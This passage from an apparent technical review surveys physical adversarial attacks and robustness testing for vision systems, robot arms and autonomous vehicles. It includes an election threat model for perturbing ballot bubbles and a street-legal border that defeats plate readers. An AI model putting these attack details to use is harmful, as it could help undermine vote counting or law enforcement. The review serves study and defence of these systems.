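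When a robot arm has a camera on its wrist, the model under attack also controls where the camera goes. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) covered a 3D object with a pattern meant to draw the arm away from its real target. In simulation, an attack that merely disrupted the arm's movements made it miss the target in only 15% of runs, because the arm recovered once the object left the camera's view. The arm missed in 82% of runs when the attack steered it towards the object, which kept the object in view.

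The object's shape also lets the attack work from a wider range of angles. Viewed almost face on, a flat patch drew the arm to itself in 73% of simulated runs, and a patterned 3D object did so in 78%. At angles above 70 degrees, where a flat patch looks very narrow, the rates were 10.6% and 34.2%.

Defenders can use movement too. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a system to move its camera towards views that reduce its uncertainty. They report that this cut the success rate of patch attacks by 95% across a range of tasks. The attacker optimises the patch over one distribution of views, but the defender then chooses the views from which the camera sees it.

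### From the file to the printed page

Many studies of sticker attacks never print a sticker. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks*, for example, describes tests on digital pictures of stickered signs. It argues that its accuracy figures are a lower bound on real-world accuracy, since printing and photographing a sticker add errors that should weaken the attack.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of that assumption in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They attacked four classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. For each classifier, they altered 1,000 bubbles with each of six types of attack at six strengths, then printed and scanned all 144,000 images. Six election-security experts picked the strengths at which the noise was too faint to notice. The table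 shows the classifiers' accuracy at those strengths for the three most effective attacks. Lower accuracy means a more effective attack.

| Classifier | L1, file | L1, paper | L2, file | L2, paper | L-infinity, file | L-infinity, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a linear model) | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| VGG-16 | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0% | 94.6% | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 100% |
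| CaiT (the largest) | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 54.0% |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that L2 and L-infinity attacks work best on digital images, and L1 and L2 attacks on printed ones. The clearest evidence comes from VGG-16, which the L-infinity attack fooled on every digital image but on none after printing. The L1 attack was weaker on the digital images but the strongest on the printed ones. The evidence from CaiT is much weaker, since L1 fooled it on just two more printed images per thousand than L2 did.

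The classifiers' robustness ranking also changed. ResNet-20 appeared defenceless on the digital images but lost almost no accuracy on the printed ones, while CaiT did equally badly on both. CaiT's 50% accuracy is also worse than it seems, because half the test bubbles were blank and the classifiers commonly read every bubble as filled. An attacker who wants to add votes only needs blank bubbles to be read as filled.

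The lower bound held in most cases. Three further attacks, which changed between one and 20 pixels, mostly became harmless when printed. But one of them was more effective against CaiT after printing, reducing its accuracy to 91.9%, compared with 99.7% in the digital file. Kamal and colleagues also tested whether the attacks that print most faithfully are the ones that survive. They used three measures of similarity between the digital and printed noise, and none predicted which attacks worked.

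The robot-arm results also weakened outside the simulator, though less sharply. Lee and colleagues tested two patterned objects in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination. The objects lured the simulated arm in 72% to 76% of trials and the real arm in 50% to 73%. Changing light from a monitor lowered the real arm's rate to between 33% and 37%. They report no real-robot results for a plain object of the same shape, so the pattern may not have caused all of these errors.

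### A search space limited by law

The law, as well as physics, can limit what an attacker can change. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) asked how a driver in Texas could defeat an automatic plate reader legally. They read the state's traffic code and three court cases as forbidding drivers to cover, coat or light up the plate, or put stickers on it. This removes the plate's characters from the search space and leaves a printed border around the plate.

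The border still cut correct readings by 49.2% across all the real photographs. Inserting it digitally, which removed lighting as a factor, cut them by 72.5%. A second version, designed to make the reader report a specific false number, succeeded in 13.8% of the real photographs.

In full sun the first border cut correct readings by 60%, but in photographs taken at night with a flash it raised them by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest that the border probably helped the detector find plates at night, when it had often missed them. They had designed the pattern partly to make the detector include the border in the area it marked as the plate.

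The legal limit makes sense for an attacker who drives past police every day and wants to give them no reason to stop the car, but a getaway driver can ignore it and cover the plate with mud. The limit also varies by state, and it rests on the authors' interpretation of the law, which no court has tested for a border of this kind.

### Possible or likely

The 82% figure for the turtle is the chance that a photograph fools the classifier once someone has printed the turtle and put it in front of the camera. The risk to a deployed system is that chance multiplied by the chance that someone does so. The experiments above estimate only the first chance. An attack that uses a physical object is possible without access to the image file, which removes one reason to think it implausible but doesn't make it probable.

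The second factor depends on what the attacker knows, what they gain and what else they could do instead. Lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle to attacking traffic sign recognition, because carmakers keep their models secret and attacks computed on other models mostly failed. A vandal could also knock the sign over instead of altering it. The plate reader in Kalidasu and Ganapathy's test was open-source, so they could compute the border on the same model they attacked. They don't claim that the border would work on another reader, or even on another plate.

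For ballots, Kamal and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically know the model, since US voting standards require manufacturers to disclose their specifications. Their attacker compromises a company that prints ballots and adds noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name. If the voter leaves the race blank, the classifier counts a vote for that candidate. If the voter chooses the rival, it sees two marks, and the model assumes that officials discard the vote. To cancel the rival's lead, the attacker has to alter a share of ballots equal to:

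lead ÷ (share of voters choosing the rival + share leaving the race blank)

If the rival leads by 50% of ballots to 49%, with 1% left blank, the attacker would need to alter about 2% of ballots. For a 95% chance of winning with 100,000 ballots cast, the share rises to about 3%. These figures assume that every altered bubble fools the classifier, which was roughly true of CaiT with printed bubbles but far from true of ResNet-20. They also assume that nobody inspects the discarded ballots, on which a person would see only one mark. Kamal and colleagues did not attack any model used in US elections.

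The plate border has the most ordinary motive of these attacks, because the driver benefits on every trip. It cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software from general instructions. Kalidasu and Ganapathy withheld that software because they feared others would adapt it to commercial plate readers. An attacker therefore needs less skill than when Athalye and colleagues printed their turtle, but still needs the model's weights or a pattern that transfers.

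## Changes of viewpoint, lighting and appearance

A camera system can fail on an unaltered object, for example when a bus stands at an odd angle or the sun is low. Semantic search looks for these failures by varying a generator's settings, such as rotation, colour or the direction of the light. Most semantic searches use one of three kinds of generator: a fixed formula, a 3D renderer or a learned image generator. These generators differ mainly in how the tester knows that the correct answer has stayed the same.

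### Formulas, renderers and learned generators

A fixed formula recalculates the pixels of an existing photograph. For brightness and contrast, Mohapatra and colleagues use:

new value = min(max((1 + c) × old value + b, 0), 1)

With c = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.8. A value of 0.6 would become 1.1, so the formula trims it to 1. Mohapatra and colleagues' hue formula turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel, and their saturation formula moves colours between grey and vivid. Two whole numbers specify a shift of the picture and three specify a square covering part of it, so a tester with enough computing time can try every case. Hue and rotation vary continuously, so for these the team writes the formula as extra layers at the front of the network, which lets existing norm-ball tools check a whole range of hues or angles. The ranges they could certify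 were 100 to 1,000 times larger than when they treated the same change as pixel noise.

When a formula alters the images, the tester chooses a range of settings and assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout it. This assumption fails at the extremes, since full lightness turns any photograph white and zero lightness turns it black. It can also fail at moderate settings if the label depends on what the formula changes. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, and changing the hue can turn a red traffic light green. A range that is safe for recognising buses may therefore be wrong for another task.

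A 3D renderer draws a scene from a description of its objects, lights and camera. The description supplies the label, such as "bus", which holds from every angle unless the bus is too far away to recognize or so close that one panel fills the frame. The tested model may also fail because the rendering is crude rather than because of the object's pose, which is a form of reality gap.

Learned generators can make changes for which nobody has a formula or a 3D model. *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to draw realistic pictures from a list of numbers called a latent code. An encoder finds a code that reproduces a given photograph. Moving the code in different directions might then change the lighting or a person's hairstyle. The search stays in a norm ball around the latent code instead of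 one around the pixels.

The label is sure to stay correct only if each direction changes a single attribute that is irrelevant to the task. The method finds its directions automatically, from the main ways the codes vary, so it doesn't guarantee this. The edits that fooled a face-recognition network included changes to hairstyle, head position and eyebrows. If new eyebrows make the face look like someone else's, the network's new answer may be correct. The encoder can also reproduce the photograph badly, causing an error before the tester edits anything. Running the model on the unedited reproduction would reveal this.

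### Searching the poses of familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues searched with a renderer. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, 20 of them vehicles and the rest mostly things found in a street. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of the images rendered from 36 ordinary viewpoints per object, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were good enough for the classifier.

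They then drew the objects on a plain background, rotated to any angle on all three axes and placed at random distances and positions in the frame. The median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Switching between bright, medium and dark light changed the accuracy for a typical object by at most 2.29 percentage points, but accuracy this low could not fall much further.

To find the smallest change that could cause an error, they started from poses that the classifier got right and varied one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. For a typical object, the smallest such change was 10.31° of yaw (turning left or right), 8.02° of pitch (tilting forwards or backwards) or 9.17° of roll (tipping sideways). Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error.

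These angles could be too large as a guide to the classifier's weakness, because a hundred random angles are 3.6° apart on average and the search may have missed smaller harmful changes. They could instead be too small, because the starting poses were random ones that the classifier happened to get right. Many of those poses may already have been close to an error, unlike a normal view of a bus.

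Alcorn and colleagues also compared search methods on the harder task of finding a pose that produces one particular wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 most common wrong labels. Random search, concentrated on the most promising distances, succeeded in 78% of attempts for a typical pair of object and label. Gradient descent with estimated slopes succeeded in 92%. Search with a differentiable renderer, which can compute slopes for the pose much as PGD does for pixels, succeeded in only 32%. The renderer's slopes were surprisingly noisy. Differences in lighting and rendering quality also make the 32% figure hard to compare with the others.

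The failures also appeared to transfer to other models. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong, but this is weak evidence of transfer because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. YOLOv3, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene, provides better evidence. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 got confidently right. Its failure rate varied greatly by object. It recognised the school bus in four of 1,350 adversarial poses, and the umbrella in 907.

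Adding adversarial poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data reduced its error on new poses of the same objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects that were not in the training data, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what these particular objects look like from all sides, which doesn't help it much to recognize a different model of bus.

### What the 3% figure measures

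Much of the 97% error rate comes from the choice of search space. A hypothetical classifier might recognise an object at any distance and from any side, but only when its pitch and roll are both within 22.5° of upright. Each angle falls in that range one time in eight, so both do one time in 64. Turning an object 180° in both pitch and roll also leaves it upright, which doubles the chance to one in 32. This classifier's accuracy would be 3.1%, about the same as Inception-v3's, yet it might work well on a road.

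Distance adds to the problem, because the object's depth varied over 28 units in the random search but only from four to eight units in the ordinary views. Alcorn and colleagues consider labelling an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. We need to know how well people label the same kind of picture to tell how many of the failures are due to the classifier.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) provide a human baseline for rotation in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They drew 51 objects without backgrounds, both upright and in random rotations. For each picture, people and models chose between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would score 50%.

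| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

People with unlimited time took about two seconds per picture, and the rotation did not lower their accuracy. The rotated pictures therefore contained enough information for a correct answer, at least when viewers had only two labels to choose from. The last three rows are vision-language models, which take both images and text. They date from 2024, so their scores don't describe current models, but they show that one general-purpose model could already match people on this test while its competitors could not.

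Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses, so the sample overrepresented difficult ones. The five networks in the table scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these scores by EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses would put their average at about 76%, still far below people. Human accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, which suggests that the networks shared a weakness and that the pictures were not inherently ambiguous.

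All five networks also stayed above 91% when the objects were turned only 10° from their usual pose. Rotations of eight to ten degrees were therefore probably harmful in the 2018 experiment because of its unusual starting poses, its older classifier or both. Ollikka and colleagues varied only the rotation, so their results don't show how well people would recognize Alcorn and colleagues' more distant objects.

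### Training on variation instead of noise

Testers who want to search viewpoints can build 3D models from photographs instead of buying them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes ViewFool, an earlier attack that does this with a neural radiance field, a network that learns from several photographs of an object to draw it from new positions. ViewFool searches for a distribution of harmful viewpoints and uses an entropy term to keep that distribution spread out. Real cameras never return to exactly the same position, so they will rarely hit a single harmful viewpoint, but they may well pass through a wide region of them.

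ViewFool tends to find similar viewpoints, which makes it less useful for training. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) instead search with a mixture of bell curves, each of which can settle on a different group of viewpoints that the classifier gets wrong. They then train the classifier on those viewpoints. They report that this significantly improved the viewpoint robustness of several classifiers. They also developed a way to certify a classifier's robustness over a range of viewpoints.

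The same approach works for weather and lighting. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the norm ball in adversarial training with a model of natural variation, G, and solve:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of the maximum over δ in Δ of L(f(G(x, δ)), y)

Here δ is a setting, such as the amount of snow, rather than a list of pixel changes, and G produces the original image with that much snow. For rotation, G is a known formula, but no formula adds convincing snow to a photograph, so Robey and colleagues train a generator on unlabelled pictures with and without snow. They build three training algorithms around G, including a counterpart of adversarial training and a form of data augmentation.

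Across twelve datasets, the resulting classifiers did better than those trained on pixel noise or with standard data augmentation. The largest gain was 30 percentage points, for classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on parts of ImageNet-C, a version with computer-generated snow, frost, blur and similar effects. The gain therefore does not directly measure performance in real snow. A generator trained on one dataset also helped on others, and combining generators helped when two changes occurred at once. Robey's later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, extends the work to certifying models against real-world shifts.

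The classifier can learn only from the variation that G produces. If the snow in G's training data is always light, G's worst case will also be light snow. If G's snow hides the symbol on a road sign, the classifier will learn to guess the symbol from whatever remains.

### Robots with a moved camera

Changes of viewpoint have become a practical problem for robot arms. Many arms now run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the arm's movements. Developers often fine-tune these models on demonstrations recorded with one fixed camera, and later somebody bumps or remounts it.

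*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on variations of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. It varied seven factors: the camera, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, image noise and the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates for five of the models on four of these factors.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting position | Lighting | Wording |
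|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 63.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 71.8% |

Fei and colleagues' headline finding, a fall in success rate from 95% to below 30%, holds for only some models. Six of the ten models succeeded in more than 90% of the unchanged tasks. Moving the camera reduced three of these to below 30% and the other three to just under 60%. A second camera on the robot's wrist explains part of the difference, because it keeps its usual view of the gripper when the main camera moves. π0 performed about as well with image noise as with changed lighting, but was among the models worst affected by moving the camera.

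Fei and colleagues moved their cameras as much as 75° around the scene or up to twice as far away, though they call these changes modest. Results for smaller changes are more worrying. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer model π0.5 on the same benchmark with the model's wrist camera masked. Turning the main camera in place by two to ten degrees cut success from 91.1% to 45.7%.

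Fei and colleagues also found that when they applied these changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, the model succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects had been independent. A robot that moves to a new room may face a different camera position, table and lamp at once, so testing one factor at a time probably overstates how well it will do.

### Repairs for a moved camera

The most direct remedy is to train on more viewpoints. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with changed starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process produced the training data and the test, so both results are for kinds of changes that were included in training.

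Huang and colleagues add a rule about what the viewpoints have in common. They show π0.5 the same moment of a task from two cameras, and penalise it if it plans different movements:

loss = usual error on both views + 0.1 × (difference between the two planned movements)²

The full method raised success with moved cameras from 16.8% to 87.2%. Training on the same pairs of images without the penalty already gave 79.8%, so most of the improvement came from the data. Mixing up the pairs, so that the penalty compared different moments, reduced success to 25.8%. Forcing a robot to treat two situations alike helps only if the right action is the same in both. On a real robot, the full method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4% with the camera in a position not used in training.

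*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's model unchanged and uses an image generator to redraw each camera picture as it would look from the camera's position during training. This takes about 37 milliseconds for two views. With the camera shifted by up to 15 centimetres and 60°, π0.5 succeeded in 69.9% of simulated tasks on average. Redrawing raised this to 94.5%, compared with 87.2% for retraining on extra viewpoints. The method needs to know where the camera is now and where it was during training. An installer can measure this once for a fixed camera, but the measurement will be wrong if the camera later slips unnoticed.

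Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, therefore make the model estimate the camera's position itself. It plans each movement as seen from the camera, estimates the rotation R between the camera and the robot's base, and computes:

movement for the robot = R × movement seen from the camera

They tested this on a real arm with five household tasks, such as wiping a table and moving a banana to a basket. With the camera turned 15° around the robot, the method raised success from 16.0% to 29.3% for π0 and from 14.7% to 33.0% for GR00T N1.7, another VLA. Both models also improved with the camera in its original position, where π0 went from 63.3% to 79.0%. The 15° shift lowered success by about 50 percentage points for the improved π0 and 47 for the original. The improved π0 kept 37% of its original-position success rate, compared with 25% before, but it still failed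 about seven times in ten after this small shift, which is too often for use in a home.

### Resisting light by ignoring colour

A model trained against a semantic change may keep its answer when the answer should change, as may a model trained against changes within a norm ball. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found a clear case of this in robots. They simulated a spotlight with six settings (hue, saturation, brightness, intensity, height and beam width) and searched for the combination that would drive a robot arm furthest off course. The search could run the robot but had no access to the model's gradients.

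The spotlight reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, to zero on all three groups of LIBERO tasks. Even spotlights chosen at random, rather than by an attacker, cut its success rate on one group from 89.4% to 7.8%.

One defence was to retrain the model on images with random changes of colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness, including every possible shift of hue. On the same group of tasks, the retrained model succeeded 89.8% of the time in normal light and 93.2% under the worst spotlight, so the defence appeared to work.

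Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the camera images. The original model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%, while the retrained model scored 90.5%, no worse than with colour. The retrained model had learned to ignore colour, which the benchmark could not reveal because its tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart two objects that differ only in colour.

They therefore gave a real robot a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape and told it which one to pick up. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates over 80 trials for each combination.

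| Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All colour changes | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| All changes except hue | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The model trained on all colour changes did about as well as a robot that picks a ball at random and never drops it. In normal light, 90% of its failures came from taking the wrong ball, compared with 12% for the original model. Shifting the hue during training had broken the validity rule, because an image of a red ball turned blue was still paired with the instruction to pick up the red one. The model therefore learned that colour words were unrelated to the colours in the image.

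Keeping the hue fixed while varying everything else solved the problem for SmolVLA. It also helped on a harder task with red and pink objects, where success in normal light was 82.5%, against 50.0% for the model trained on all colour changes. The evidence from π0.5 is much weaker. In normal light, π0.5 picked the right ball in 47.5% of trials before training and 51.3% after the hue-preserving version, a difference well within the margin of error. Under the spotlight it improved from 18.8% to 55.0% because the training had made it better at grasping in bad light, but it had not learned the colours, and nearly all its remaining failures involved the wrong ball.

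Fei and colleagues found a similar problem with language. Rewording the instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but this was weak evidence that it understood them, because on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually still went for the soup.

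## Searching for failures in simulation

A car or a robot acts over time, so it can fail because of the order and timing of events even when every camera image is easy to interpret. For example, a pedestrian may step off the kerb, stop, and start walking again just as the car starts to move. Staging thousands of such encounters with real cars would be slow and dangerous, so engineers use falsification, in which an algorithm searches a simulator for an encounter in which the car violates a safety requirement.

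### From a scenario to a score

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures of a self-driving car at a junction and later repeated some of the scenarios on a test track. Their search had four steps:

1. Describe the scenario with a few parameters. The car turns right while a pedestrian crosses in front of it at one metre per second, hesitates and walks on. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and waits for 1 to 3 seconds. These three numbers are the whole search space.
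2. Turn the safety requirement into a score. The centre of the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, so the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5. A negative score is a violation, and a small positive one is a near miss.
3. Simulate the scenario. The simulator feeds artificial sensor readings to the car's complete driving software and records the distance at every moment.
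4. Pick new parameters and repeat, looking for low scores.

With s for the three settings and S for their permitted ranges, the task is to find an s in S for which:

score(s) = (minimum over time of the distance between car and pedestrian) − 2.5 m < 0

This is the general problem from the start of the report, with a safety score in place of the loss. The validity rule also changes, because an unrestricted search can produce collisions that no driver could have avoided. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) mentions penalising scenarios in which the other road users break traffic rules as one remedy.

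Many requirements combine several conditions. Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", from which software can calculate a score. For example, Corso and colleagues consider the requirement that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), because either gap alone is enough to meet the requirement. The score for the whole flight is the lowest value over time. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, the score at that moment is 1,500. This score doesn't reflect that they are almost level, which could mislead a search, and Corso and colleagues describe ways of rescaling such terms.

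Fremont and colleagues kept their search small by varying only three numbers. If a tester instead chooses one of ten disturbances at each of 50 moments, there are 10^50 possible sequences. An optimiser can vary a whole sequence and keep the versions that score lowest. Tree search builds the sequence step by step and returns to the most promising beginnings. With reinforcement learning, testers train an adversary to choose each disturbance based on the current state of the simulation.

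With only three numbers to vary, Fremont and colleagues could find failures by random sampling. They drew 1,294 sets of values, and about 2% produced a violation. The scores showed that most violations lay in one cluster, but no simple rule connected the settings to the danger, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the cluster.

### The likeliest failure

Any violation completes a falsification search, including one that needs a gust of wind, a sensor fault and a sprinting pedestrian within the same second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. It requires a disturbance model p, which gives the probability of each sequence of disturbances x and comes from experts or recorded data. The tester then solves:

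choose x to maximise p(x), provided that the system fails under x

The algorithm can lower the safety score until a run fails, then search for more probable failures. It can instead minimise the safety score minus a multiple of p(x) throughout, which may be easier to optimise.

According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. The most likely failure can also be a small part of the total risk. Suppose one failing sequence has a probability of one in 1,000, while 100 variations on a different failure each have a probability of one in 10,000. Adaptive stress testing would return the single sequence, although the variations together are ten times as likely.

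### How often failures occur

The plain way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios from p, simulate them and count the failures. If the true rate is r, then N runs produce about N × r failures, and chance typically moves that count up or down by its square root. The relative error is therefore:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × r)

Estimating a system's failure rate with an error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs, or more than 30 years on a single machine at ten seconds per run. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million still takes about three million random runs without a failure.

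Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution q and calculates:

failure rate ≈ average over runs of (1 if the run fails, 0 if not) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose pedestrians hesitate in one crossing in 10,000 and the car hits 1% of those who do, so the failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes pedestrians hesitate in half of all simulated crossings. Out of 20,000 runs, 10,000 contain a hesitation and about 100 end in a collision. The tester weights each collision by the real hesitation rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. A plain estimate with the same 10% error would need 5,000 times as many runs.

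Fewer runs are enough only if the tester knows where the failures are. If the car also hits one in a million pedestrians who don't hesitate, the true collision rate is about twice the estimate, but the 10,000 runs without a hesitation will almost certainly contain no such collision. The correction also relies on p. If real pedestrians hesitate ten times as often as the tester assumed, the real risk from hesitation is ten times the estimate, however many runs the tester makes.

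Corso and colleagues describe several ways to find a good q. The cross-entropy method starts with q near p and repeatedly shifts it towards the scenarios that scored worst. Other methods learn from earlier, weaker versions of the system, which fail more often but in related ways.

Multilevel splitting estimates the rate of a rare failure without an explicit q. It divides the failure into a series of more likely steps, such as passing within ten metres of the pedestrian, then within eight, and so on down to a collision. At each step, the algorithm keeps the runs that got close enough, copies them and varies the copies. If there are six steps and one run in ten passes each, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where the errors at each step are independent, a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,000 in all, plus the extra runs needed to make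 the copies differ.

Failure rates matter because the frequency of a situation can outweigh how badly the system handles it. The expected number of failures per mile is:

sum over situations of (times met per mile) × (chance of failing when met)

If a car meets a situation every 10,000 miles and fails in it 1% of the time, that situation causes one failure per million miles. A rarer situation that the car meets every 100 million miles and always fails in causes one per 100 million miles. The common situation therefore adds 100 times as much risk, unless failures in the rare one do more harm. A falsification search could easily give the opposite impression, because every run of the rare situation fails, while 99 out of 100 runs of the common one look safe.

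### From the simulator to the test track

All these estimates describe the simulated system. The difference between its behaviour and the real system's is called the reality gap. Fremont and colleagues measured this gap directly by staging seven of their simulated cases on a test track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform and a real Lincoln running the open-source Apollo driving software. Their simulator contained a detailed copy of the track.

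| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the requirement | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to those of failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs of scenarios that failed in simulation were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track.

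The figure of five out of eight is very imprecise, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the eight runs as independent when they came from only two cases. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence. If simulation had no bearing on the track results, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall in the first group by chance less than 1% of the time, again assuming independent runs. The simulator therefore probably did help to find dangerous tests, but the study can't show what share of simulated failures are real.

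The one unsafe track run of a case that was safe in simulation also suggests that the score is an incomplete guide to danger. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two cases that Fremont and colleagues considered robustly safe. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres. They had classed the case as marginal because nearby settings caused failures, and this classification was a better warning than the score.

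Repeated runs of the same case could fail for different reasons. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of that case, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and overtaking. In one run of the other failing case, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Fixing only the detector would not have addressed most of the unsafe runs.

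Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality by taking four track runs with accurate position records and simulating each five times, using the timings measured on the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod distance, which is the largest mismatch between two runs in either position (in metres) or timing (in seconds). The distance between real and simulated paths was 5 to 11, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations with identical settings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly. Other possible causes were differences in the starting position, the sensor readings and the speed of the computers. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

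Search widens the gap between simulation and reality because every simulated score contains some error, and an algorithm that picks the lowest scores will favour scenarios in which the error made the car look less safe than it is. Simulated failures should therefore tend to be milder in reality, even if the simulator is right on average. A tester can reduce this effect by looking for clusters of failures, as Fremont and colleagues did, instead of taking the single worst case.

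Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) propose checking simulated failures against existing recordings. A tester describes the failing scene in a formal language, for example as a car 4 to 10 metres ahead and not in a junction. An algorithm finds matching real recordings, and the tester runs the perception software on them. If the software handles them correctly, the simulated failure may have come from the artificial sensor data. The method works only for single moments, so it can't check the hesitating pedestrian scenario, where the danger depends on timing. It also can't check a scene that nobody has recorded.

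### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Building an accurate simulator for a robot that relies on cameras can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict failures without one. Their system, RoboART, edits photographs from the robot's cameras and checks how unfamiliar the results are to its policy, the model that turns images into movements. It works as follows:

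1. An image generator edits 100 photographs from the start of normal episodes, for example by making the light blue or adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four attempts at each edit, or rejects them all.
2. The policy converts each edited image into its internal representation, a long list of numbers. RoboART measures how far this lies from the nearest representations of normal images.
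3. It flags an image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of normal images flagged matches the robot's normal failure rate.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that it does not flag.

If RoboART flags 80 of 100 images with a blue light, for instance, it predicts that the robot will succeed 20% of the time under that light. The robot never moves during this test, even in simulation. The prediction assumes that a policy's failure rate roughly equals the share of starting scenes that are unfamiliar to it.

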